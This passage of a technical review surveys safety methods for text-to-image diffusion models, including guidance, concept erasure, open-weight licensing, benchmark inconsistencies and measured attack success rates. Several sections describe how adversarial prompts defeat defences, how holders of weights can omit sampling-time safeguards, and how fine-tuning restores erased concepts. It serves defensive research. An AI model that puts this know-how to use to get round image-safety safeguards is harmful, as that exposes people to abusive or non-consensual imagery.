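Evidence conflicts on when to intervene against harmful content. *Safety-Guided Flow* worked best against nudity when it applied guidance only during the early steps. In a case study from *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), intervening at later timesteps had a stronger effect, and the best setting replaced zombies with ordinary people in suits. However, images in that study often became safer at later timesteps without any intervention, so the intervention may not explain the whole effect.

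### Would switching stop harmful content?

Near access-freeness limits the probability of any set of outputs, so in principle it covers nudity as well as copying. A limit of hundreds of bits can all but rule out an exact copy, as Vyas and colleagues argue, because any one image is so improbable. But nudity covers a vast number of different images, and no realistic model produces it that rarely, so the same limit would allow nudity in every output. The limit also counts every difference between the models, including harmless ones. If the unrestricted model only sharpened textures in the last few steps, it could use up much of the limit without making anything less safe.

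Without a useful bound, the result depends on how the two models interact, and neither model can rule out an image on its own. Suppose a single number represents the image. Each step of the safe model moves it halfway towards −1, and each step of the unrestricted model moves it halfway towards 1. If the models alternate, the number soon swings between −⅓ and ⅓, and the final value depends on which model goes last. Similarly, an image produced by alternating the models might show a person who is only partly clothed.

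Giving each model a continuous block of steps also has risks. A safe model that runs only late may start from a layout that is already harmful. If it runs only early, the unrestricted model may put the harm back, just as the fox became a dog halfway through. A single schedule probably won't work for every kind of harm.

Averaging scores has a better theoretical case, because its target is a product of the two models' distributions. Suppose the unrestricted model produces nudity half the time for a certain prompt, the safe model does so one time in a million, and the two otherwise agree. Their square-root product would then contain nudity about one time in a thousand. If the sampler reaches this product, it will produce nudity far less often than the unrestricted model, but still a thousand times more often than the safe model alone.

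The relevant baseline is therefore the safe model alone. In CPR, the second model adds information from the private images, which the first model lacks. When a safety-trained model is combined with its original, the original can add only better quality or a wider range of subjects. Combining them makes sense only if safety training has noticeably damaged the model, because otherwise the original adds risk without any benefit.

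No published test appears to switch between a safety-trained diffusion model and its base model and measure how much harmful content results. Liao and colleagues' experiment with a safe and an unsafe add-on comes close, but it subtracts the unsafe add-on's prediction instead of alternating between the two. Han and Lee's controller acts only at selected steps, but it steers a single frozen model.

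*GuardPaint* (2026) brings in an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, partway through generation. At selected timesteps, the system decodes the unfinished image, and a separate model checks it for unsafe regions. If the checker finds one, the inpainting model generates possible replacements for that region. The system accepts a replacement only if it improves the safety score and passes tests of quality and fit to the prompt; otherwise the original model carries on. The inpainting model runs only when the checker finds a problem, rather than on a fixed schedule, but harm that the checker misses goes uncorrected.

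## Stable Diffusion and later open releases: who can remove the constraint

All the methods so far assume that the person running the sampler wants the constraint to work. A company can make sure of that if it runs the model itself, but not if it publishes the weights, because other people then choose the sampling code. Stable Diffusion's weights became public in 2022, and within months there were signs that people were leaving out its safeguard.

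### An optional safety checker

Other developers had responded to harmful training data by keeping their models private, offering them only through a guarded service, or publishing models trained on heavily filtered data. Stable Diffusion's developers published a model trained on largely unfiltered data from LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web. LAION-5B's creators had labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in, and they advised against using models trained on the collection in real products without careful study.

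Stable Diffusion's public code included a safety checker, a classifier that examines each finished image and withholds it if it looks sexually explicit. To test whether people kept it switched on, Schramowski and colleagues tried Lexica, the website that supplied their benchmark prompts, which had just added its own image generator. They gave it prompts for images that they knew the checker would withhold, and the site produced them, apparently without restriction. They judged this only from the site's output, so it isn't certain how the site was set up.

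Lexica was a public site, so its ordinary users would have lost the safeguard without choosing to. Safe Latent Diffusion would have been just as easy to leave out, because it is also part of the sampling code. Whoever runs that code decides whether a constraint applies, however well it performs in tests.

### Three kinds of user

A cooperative developer downloads a model, builds a product on it, and wants the product to behave well. This developer has no reason to remove a constraint but could still lose it by accident, for example by switching to a faster sampler that lacks it. A developer who relies on Hugging Face's version of Safe Latent Diffusion may also have to maintain the code, because Hugging Face no longer tests it.

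Users of a hosted service can't change the sampling code, so they can only defeat the constraint with a prompt. The attack success rates in earlier sections measure this risk.

Someone who holds the weights can run a sampler without the constraint. The published unsafe rates don't show what this person can produce, because researchers measured those rates with the constraint on. A mathematical proof doesn't cover this case either, since it applies only to the sampler it describes.

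The same model can have all three kinds of user. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, December 3, 2026) describes a hosted service for the company's newest image model. It also describes licenses that let companies fine-tune FLUX weights on their own data and run them on their own machines. Only a contract stops those companies from removing a sampling-time constraint.

### Reversing the guidance

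Schramowski and colleagues see a risk that someone could reverse their guidance to produce harmful images. They also see a risk of censorship, because an operator could quietly suppress any subject that a prompt can describe. They say that anyone who uses the method should state openly which content it suppresses.

What a person gains by reversing the guidance depends on what the developer releases with the model. Safe Latent Diffusion adds only a list of words to the release, and the harm prediction comes from the model itself. Anyone with the weights can already prompt for harmful content directly, so reversing the guidance gives them little new.

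If a developer publishes the Safe Denoiser's unsafe examples or Signed Rectified Flow's unsafe add-on with the weights, a malicious user could gain something the original model lacks. A hosted service faces less risk because it can use such material without releasing it.

### How well concept erasure survives further training

Concept erasure puts the constraint in the weights, so switching samplers doesn't remove it. Some erasure methods are close relatives of negative guidance. In one recent example, the training target for the unwanted concept h is

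ε(x) − λ · [ε(x | h) − ε(x)]

where both predictions come from the original model. This is guidance away from the concept, which training then builds into the network.

Further training can undo some of this erasure, even when nobody intends it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues reported in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated images could bring back erased concepts. People often fine-tune open-weight models to add a style or a particular subject, so even a developer who wants to keep the concepts erased could bring them back.

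Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They erased the concept "gun" with several methods, then trained each resulting model for 200 steps on four photographs of a particular dog to teach it to draw that dog. The table shows how often each model produced a gun before and after this training, on the basic test and under an adversarial attack called UDA.

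| Erasure method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | UDA, before | UDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 30% | 64% | 70% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Every rate in the table rose, although the dog pictures had nothing to do with guns. The damage was partial and uneven. The success rate of a second adversarial attack, P4D, fell from 47% to 24% against ESD. With LoRA, a different fine-tuning technique, ESD's rate on the basic test rose only to 6%.

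SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, uses the training target above. They found that some attention heads, small units inside the network's attention layers, change little during ordinary fine-tuning. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched during erasure. The idea is that later training tends to restore these heads to their original behaviour, so an erasure that depends on them won't last.

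Protecting some heads clearly helped. Without any protection, the rate on the basic test rose from 0% to 34% after the dog training. It is less clear that the choice of heads mattered. Protecting either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones gave a final rate of 4%, compared with 6% for SHACE. SHACE resisted the UDA attack much better than those two versions, but it already had most of that advantage before the dog training.

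Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of eleven erasure methods in *SPQR*. They fine-tuned each model on harmless data, such as ordinary captioned photographs, medical images or captions in other languages. After full fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, RECE and UCE had the best robustness scores, and Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn had the worst. AdvUnlearn was trained to resist adversarial prompts, so resistance to such prompts doesn't seem to carry over to fine-tuning.

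It is hard to tell from this study how much safety the models lost. The robustness score is

1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in a harm score that runs from 0 to 100. A model that didn't change would therefore score 0.5, and anything higher would mean that fine-tuning had made it safer. But the formula doesn't seem to match the published results. One method, Salun, had a harm score of only 0.2 before fine-tuning, so its robustness could be at most 0.55, yet the paper reports values up to 1.000. The ranking may still be informative, and Alam and colleagues themselves advise readers to rely on it more than on the size of the scores.

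Another of their results, which doesn't depend on that formula, is that fine-tuning improved FID for all eleven methods, in some cases by more than 50 points. A developer who checked only image quality would conclude that the fine-tuning had gone well and could miss a loss of safety.

All of this concerns harmless training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing erasure method, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately trains the model on the erased concept. Erasure still makes misuse harder than a sampling-time constraint does, because a user has to train the model further to restore a concept but can leave out the constraint without any training.

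### Adding guidance to an erased model

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found that adding guidance to catch what erasure misses often gives disappointing results. They added either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 models modified by an erasure method called DUO at four strengths. They tested these combinations on 150 violent prompts from I2P and 95 adversarial nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The table gives the unsafe rates. The last column shows Safe Latent Diffusion with a learned embedding, explained below, in place of its list of harmful words.

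| Harm and erasure strength | Erasure alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE | Safe Latent Diffusion with learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, strongest | 39.3% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Violence, strong | 24.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Violence, weak | 38.7% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 12.0% |
| Violence, weakest | 81.3% | 42.0% | 42.7% | 24.0% |
| Nudity, strongest | 10.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
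| Nudity, strong | 7.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 2.1% |
| Nudity, weak | 28.4% | 28.4% | 31.6% | 1.1% |
| Nudity, weakest | 55.8% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 6.3% |

Of the sixteen combinations that used ordinary harmful words, four were less safe than erasure alone and one was no different. Six improved by five percentage points or less. The other five improved more, and where erasure had barely reduced violence, adding guidance roughly halved the unsafe rate. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Guidance helped least where erasure had already removed most of the unsafe output, and the study covers only one erasure method.

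Shin and colleagues' explanation is that an erased model no longer responds to explicit harmful words. Guidance relies on that response to find the direction to avoid. For the element in the earlier examples, the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the harmful words. If erasure lowers the 0.6 to 0.2, the harmful words no longer change the prediction, so guidance has nothing to subtract. An adversarial prompt that avoids the erased words could still produce a harmful image.

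After erasure, guidance with a negative prompt could even move the image towards the harm. Suppose erasure uses the training target in the previous section with λ = 1. The prediction for the harmful words becomes 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, on the opposite side of the no-prompt prediction from the real harm. A negative prompt then gives −0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 5.05, compared with 2.45 for ordinary guidance, so it moves the element further towards the harm. DUO trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images instead of this target, so the example may not explain Shin and colleagues' results.

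To fix this, they search for an embedding that makes the erased model produce harmful images, then steer away from that embedding instead of relying on words. This worked much better, especially against nudity, but it changed the images more. For the most weakly erased nudity model, average similarity to the original images fell from 0.80 with erasure alone to 0.71.

The existence of such an embedding shows that DUO hid the concept rather than removing it. Publishing the embedding is also risky, because the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a harmful image when Shin and colleagues gave it the embedding as a prompt.

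### What Black Forest Labs does with its open models

Black Forest Labs, whose founders had earlier worked on widely used open models, makes the FLUX family of image generators. It puts safeguards at several stages rather than relying on the sampler alone. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the process for its FLUX.2 models. Black Forest Labs filters pornography and known child sexual abuse material out of the training data, then fine-tunes the model to suppress certain concepts. It supplies filters with the weights, and after release it watches for misuse and asks websites to take down offending material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse images online, helps with the data filtering. Black Forest Labs became a member in March 2025 (IWF, 2025).

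Before releasing five FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired a testing firm, Cinder, to attack them with about 3,800 prompts meant to produce child abuse images or intimate images of real people made without their consent. Cinder disguised the purpose of some prompts and included photographs for the model to alter in others, and people judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as in other popular open-weight models. Its safety fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

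These results are encouraging for people who use the models as released, but the tests didn't measure what happens after someone fine-tunes a model. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, but gives no evidence. Li and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the company also suppresses concepts by fine-tuning. Its filtering of the training data may be harder to undo. The company also acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw a model if someone finds a weakness after release.

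Black Forest Labs' rules on filters depend on the model and the licence. Its *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the official description of one of its smaller models, gives the rules for the "klein" series, and its *FLUX.2 dev* gives those for the larger "dev" model. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) sets out the rules for paying customers who run a "dev" model themselves. Its *flux 1 kontext dev* describes how much customers can change on the company's hosted service.

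| Model and access | Terms | Rule on filters |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev, downloaded | Non-commercial licence | Filters or human review required |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B, downloaded | Non-commercial licence | Filters or human review required |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B, downloaded | Apache 2.0 | Filters encouraged |
| FLUX dev models, run by paying customers in the EU | Commercial licence | Filters or human review required |
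| FLUX.1 Kontext pro, hosted | Service terms | Some filters fixed, others adjustable |

The 4B model has the loosest rule. It can run on a consumer graphics card with about 13 gigabytes of memory, and Black Forest Labs recommends it for fine-tuning. The company says the klein models, which it expected people to use most widely on their own machines, had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests. This may partly justify the looser rule.

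None of these licences requires a particular sampling method. A customer could comply without using guidance, by filtering finished images or having people check them. Black Forest Labs has continued to publish weights under its own licences. Its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (October 2026) announced a model with 5.6 billion parameters, including a version meant for fine-tuning.

### What licences and laws can enforce

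A licence gives the developer a way to act against users it can identify, though it can't stop a sampler from running. Black Forest Labs may check at random whether known users of FLUX.2 dev have filters or human review in place. Its commercial terms for EU customers, revised in August 2026, let it require reasonable filters of its choosing. Customers must also report how many images they generate, delete the model when their licence ends, and cover the cost of legal claims arising from their images. These rules give a company with a product and a reputation to protect good reason to comply, but they have much less effect on someone who generates images privately.

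Two laws covering AI-generated images also do not require private users to keep a safety term in the sampler. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 applies once an image is published. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect, which helps people identify an image after it is made. Laws against making or possessing child abuse images can still apply to private use.

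Some companies have also voluntarily committed to child-safety principles drawn up with Thorn, a nonprofit (Thorn, *Annual Progress Report*, 2025). The principles include hosting models responsibly and preventing services from spreading access to harmful tools. These commitments matter for open-weight models because people often share modified versions through a few large websites. A website that removes models built for abuse makes them harder to find, though it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

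### Why use a constraint that people can remove?

The harmless-looking prompts in I2P suggest that many people who get a harmful image may never have wanted one. People who get one by accident have no motive to remove a constraint, and many wouldn't know how. A constraint that the standard code applies by default protects them and everyone who builds on that code without changing it.

Ordinary users may switch off a default constraint that slows generation, spoils harmless pictures or blocks legitimate work, and they then lose its protection against accidents. Developers of open-weight models therefore have a reason to prefer a method with few drawbacks for users, such as the Safe Denoiser, over Safe Text Embedding Guidance, which needs too much memory for many home computers.

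Whether users can remove the constraint matters much less for hosted services, because the company runs the sampler. The company can keep the constraint on for every request, update it when a new attack appears, and combine it with filters. It can also inspect an image while it forms and stop the run if the image looks unsafe. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this purpose that works across nine image models.

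Inspecting a half-finished image usually means running the model's decoder, which turns the latent into a picture, but doing so repeatedly is slow. Yang and colleagues replace the decoder with a much simpler linear formula that produces a rough picture and needs only about 100 examples to fit to a new model. The program then blurs away some of the noise and passes the picture to a detector that all the models share. They trained this detector on nearly clean images first and noisier ones later. In their tests, the linear formula cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory use by over 97%. The detector's F1 score, which combines how many unsafe images it catches with how often its warnings are right, was more than 30% better than that of earlier methods.

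Stopping a 50-step run at step 10 would save four fifths of the network runs for that request. But the user would get no image, whereas guidance might have returned a harmless version. A service could try guidance first and stop only if the image still looked unsafe.

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has a further reason to put a constraint in the sampler. Fine-tuning may weaken an erasure without anyone noticing, but it doesn't change the sampling code. It also doesn't change the weights of a separate critic, so the critic should still work, although the company would need to test it on the new model's images. Guidance that relies on the model's own representation of harm is more vulnerable to fine-tuning, which could change that representation.

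Different audiences also need different limits. Safe Latent Diffusion has four settings, so an operator can run one model with different limits for an adult artist and a small child, whereas a model with nudity erased has the same limit for both. On Black Forest Labs' hosted service, developers can adjust the filter for gore but can't change or remove the filters for child abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

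## What the methods share and where they differ

The methods in the table below all act in the sampling code, so they are easy to remove. They differ in what an operator must supply and in what they provide in return. The fifth column shows how many network runs each method adds to the two that ordinary classifier-free guidance needs.

| Method | What it combines | What the operator must have | Guarantee | Extra runs per step | Separate models? |
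|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composable Diffusion (NOT) | Predictions for a wanted and an unwanted prompt | Words for the unwanted concept | None | 1 | No |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Predictions for the user's prompt and a list of harms | A list of harms | None | 1 | No |
| Conflict-aware guidance | The same, using one category of harm at a time | Lists sorted by category | None | 1 per category | No |
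| Dynamic Negative Guidance | Predictions with and without the unwanted concept | A description or model of the concept, and a first guess at the risk | Correct negation if every estimate is exact | 1 | Optional |
| Han and Lee's controller | Predictions for the user's prompt and for harm | Harmful words, and prompts for training | None | 1, at the steps where it acts | A small controller |
| Safe Denoiser | The denoiser's estimate and an average of stored images | A negation set | None in the working version | 0 | No |
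| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | The prompt's embedding and a critic's gradient | A critic | None | A backward pass at each update | A critic |
| Modular Energy Steering | The denoising step and a critic's gradient | A list of forbidden concepts | None | 0, plus a run of the critic | A critic |
| Barrier functions | The denoising step and the smallest allowed correction | An exact formula for what is allowed | Every output satisfies the formula if each step meets its condition exactly | 0 | No |
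| Consensus sampling | Several models' probabilities for a finished output | The number of models that are safe | A limit on the chance of unsafe output | 0, but every model scores each finished output | Yes |
| CPR | A safe model and one guided by private images | A model that never saw those images | A limit on copying, with gaps in the proofs | Up to double the computation | Yes |

The useful guarantees all depend on things that are hard to get for nudity or violence. Barrier functions need an exact formula, and consensus sampling needs models that rarely produce the harm. Methods that need only a list of words are the easiest to set up, but they have no guarantees.

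Tan and colleagues' larger critic made generation about two and a half times slower without any extra runs of the diffusion network, so counting those runs doesn't fully measure how much computation a method needs.

### Why the published scores do not line up

Schramowski and colleagues report an FID of 14.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no safety method, while Kim and colleagues report 25.04 for the same unprotected model. This gap of 10.6 is more than twice the effect of Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting, which worsened FID to 18.76 in Schramowski and colleagues' tests. Comparing that 18.76 with Kim and colleagues' 25.04 would wrongly suggest that the safety method had greatly improved the model.

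Part of the gap probably comes from sample size, since Schramowski and colleagues used about 30,000 images and Kim and colleagues used 10,000. Even two random batches of real photographs would have an FID above zero, because chance differences between them raise the score, and those differences grow as the batches shrink. *TeTIm-Eval* (2022), which compares image generators on 300 captioned pictures, warns that FID is unreliable for small samples.

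But sample size can't be the whole explanation. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) also generated 10,000 images with the unprotected model and got 17.23. They used a different sampler from Kim and colleagues, and the two teams may have compared their images with different photographs. Two other teams, discussed earlier, got 20.50 and 23.22.

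Comparing each method with its own baseline only partly solves the problem. Safe Latent Diffusion raised FID by 27% in Yousaf and colleagues' test and by 46% in Kim and colleagues'. Xiang and colleagues report an FID of 52.11 for the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 captions, but give no figure for the unprotected model.

Unsafe rates vary even more, because researchers define "unsafe" differently. Schramowski and colleagues had NudeNet flag only exposed genitals. Xiang and colleagues count any exposed body part with a probability above 0.5, while Kim and colleagues use a threshold of 0.6.

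The measured effect of a safety method depends on which body parts are counted. On images from I2P prompts, Yousaf and colleagues report that NudeNet found 613 exposed body parts without a safety method and 333 with Safe Latent Diffusion, a cut of 46%. Bellies and armpits made up 279 of the original 613. Counting only genitals in the same images, the number fell from 40 to 13, a cut of 68%.

Two papers can also use the same benchmark name for different sets of prompts. The original Ring-A-Bell collection has 285 prompts about nudity. Kim and colleagues followed earlier papers in using 79 of them, while Yousaf and colleagues used a set of 107. Safe Latent Diffusion's attack success rate was 48.1% on the set of 79 and 98.1% on the set of 107. Yousaf and colleagues used the method's medium setting, and Kim and colleagues may have used a different one.

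Even the number of sampling steps can matter, because a 10-step warm-up takes up a fifth of a 50-step run but more than a third of a 28-step run. Most of these papers use 50 steps, but *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 28.

The most reliable comparisons come from a single paper that ran every method under the same conditions. A few papers also share a protocol. *Decoupled Safety Control* gives the same figures as Kim and colleagues for the unprotected model and several older methods, including the FID of 25.04, so its new results are easier to compare with theirs, provided its own runs followed the same procedure. But a method's developers usually choose the settings for the methods they compare it with, so even a shared protocol can favour the newest method.

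### What FID and CLIP scores miss

Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIP scores understate how much safety methods degrade a model's output. FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so a model can draw two dogs instead of three without any penalty. CLIP scores do measure this, but CLIP is poor at counting and at judging how objects relate to each other. In one of their examples, an image with the wrong number and colours of vases got a higher CLIP score than the correct one.

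They used TIFA, the measure from the *CPR* experiments, which turns each prompt into questions with known answers. For "three golden retrievers", the questions might be whether the picture contains dogs, what breed they are and how many there are. A vision-language model answers from the image alone, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the prompt. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about two thirds of them yes-or-no.

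The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the average over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P.

| Method | What it changes | TIFA | Relative fall | CLIP score | FID | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | – | 76.3 | – | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 75.4 | 1.2% | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | Denoising network | 74.8 | 2.0% | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
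| Safe Latent Diffusion | Sampling | 73.9 | 3.1% | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 6.2% | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | Denoising network | 69.9 | 8.4% | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 17.3% | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | Denoising network | 62.6 | 18.0% | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.7 | 20.4% | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
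| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 21.2% | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES is the clearest case of a problem that shows up in TIFA but not in FID or CLIP scores. Its FID is better than the unprotected model's, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower, and on questions about food it fell from 84.1 to 71.1. The drop on food wasn't visible in its CLIP score, which was nearly the same for every category of question.

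The criticism of CLIP scores is only partly fair. Across the ten rows, the CLIP score ranks the models in the same order as TIFA, except for a tie between Safe Latent Diffusion and DES. A developer who took small drops in CLIP score seriously would have ranked these methods correctly, but might have underestimated how much less faithful to the prompt some of them had become.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the only sampling-time constraint in the TIFA test, had a worse FID than AdvUnlearn but scored almost 11 points higher on TIFA. Here FID is misleading in the opposite direction, because it overstates the damage to the model. This is encouraging for sampling-time methods, but the medium setting also blocked few attacks, and a stronger setting might lower the TIFA score more.

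On GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts about objects, Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the overall score by only 3.9%, but it lowered the share of correct images for prompts with two objects from 34.9% to 25.8%. A rise in the counting score from 36.9% to 40.0% helped offset that drop in the average.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss in TIFA to the text encoder. Safety training can move the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together and change which prompts are neighbours, so that the model confuses things it used to distinguish. For DES, the categories whose neighbours changed most also lost most, with a correlation of −0.90 across 11 categories. Their own method, SAGE, provides better evidence. It adds two terms to DES's training to preserve the embeddings' spread and neighbourhoods, and with both terms the TIFA score rose from 71.6 to 75.4.

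This can't explain the loss from Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the text encoder and its embeddings unchanged. SAFREE and Safe Text Embedding Guidance move embeddings during sampling, so they might cause similar confusion when they alter a harmless prompt. Yousaf and colleagues did not test either on TIFA.

### When should the sampler act?

In a 50-step run, Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting does nothing for the first 10 steps, while the Safe Denoiser stops after about the first 11. The two methods therefore act on nearly separate parts of the run.

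Much of the disagreement about when to intervene comes from different goals. Schramowski and colleagues want to keep the picture's composition and change only its details, so they let the layout form during a warm-up period before they intervene. Kim and colleagues want to prevent images that are harmful as a whole, so they intervene while the layout is forming. Schramowski and colleagues also drop the warm-up in their maximum setting, which puts protection first.

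The best time to apply a correction also depends on the kind of correction. The Safe Denoiser's average of stored images spoils fine detail late in the run, but a prediction based on harmful words doesn't, so it can be useful later. The best time probably depends on the harm too. Safe Latent Diffusion's weak setting waits 15 steps and can still remove superficial blood, but by then a naked figure may be part of the layout.

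Yu and Moon favour strong guidance early and little later, because the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps. But their method, SP-Guard, also uses early steps to estimate how unsafe the prompt is, so it has to balance the accuracy of that estimate against how soon it responds.

Han and Lee let a controller learn how strongly to push, but their reward already favours certain schedules. It gives more weight to lowering the estimated unsafe score late in the run than early. It also penalises the square of each push, so two pushes at half strength incur half the penalty of one at full strength, which encourages the controller to spread its pushes out. A different reward could produce a different schedule, so the learned one doesn't establish when samplers in general should act.

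Intervening early can also introduce errors. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) studies ordinary guidance, without a safety term. In one example, strong guidance throughout the run turned a vague dark patch into a fifth cup early on, and the cup remained in the final image. A learned schedule with weaker early guidance produced four cups. A strong early safety intervention could presumably change the number of objects in the same way, and FID would be unlikely to show it.

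For nudity, the case for intervening early is stronger than the case for intervening late, though it comes mainly from one method on old versions of Stable Diffusion. *Safety-Guided Flow* varied only when it applied its guidance and found that early windows worked best against nudity. Safe Latent Diffusion's four settings change the warm-up, threshold and strength together, so their results don't show the effect of waiting alone. The case study in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* seems to favour later intervention, but its best setting is labelled "50 steps", which could mean a later stage of one run or a run with more steps.

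### Accidents and attacks

A method that works well for users who don't want harmful images may do little to stop users who do. Yousaf and colleagues' results show this for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. RECE, which edits the model's weights, is included for comparison.

| Prompts | No method | Safe Latent Diffusion | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 34.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | 42.7% | 31.5% | 6.5% |
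| P4D | 82.4% | 74.3% | 26.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 80.4% | 74.3% | 36.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 98.1% | 15.9% |

Real users wrote the I2P prompts, and the other four sets are adversarial. Safe Latent Diffusion removed 39% of the unsafe images on the I2P prompts, 8% on MMA-Diffusion and none on Ring-A-Bell. Similarly, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAFREE cut the number of exposed body parts on I2P prompts from 851 to 263 but lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate only from 98.1% to 76.6%.

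Attacks don't weaken every method equally. MMA-Diffusion's prompts, for example, target defences that read text, whereas the Safe Denoiser compares images.

The same failure rate also means different things for accidents and attacks. For accidents, a service can estimate how many users will see a harmful image by multiplying the rate by the number of risky requests. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Concept Removal Guidance let through 16.4% of MMA-Diffusion attacks, one of the lower rates for a sampling-time method. If each attempt had an independent 16.4% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would work 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts fail every time, but a low rate per image still offers less protection against attackers than it seems to.

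Most of the published rates also come from fixed lists of prompts that are older than the newer defences, so they measure only how well a defence handles old attacks. Han and Lee's attacks on their own controller are an exception. Yousaf and colleagues ran a different test, U3-Attack, which searches for harmless-looking phrases whose embeddings match those of forbidden ones. It succeeded in at least 84% of cases against the unprotected model, but in at most 2.3% against SAGE. The only other defence tested was AdvUnlearn, which also changes the text encoder, so the test did not cover any sampling-time constraint.
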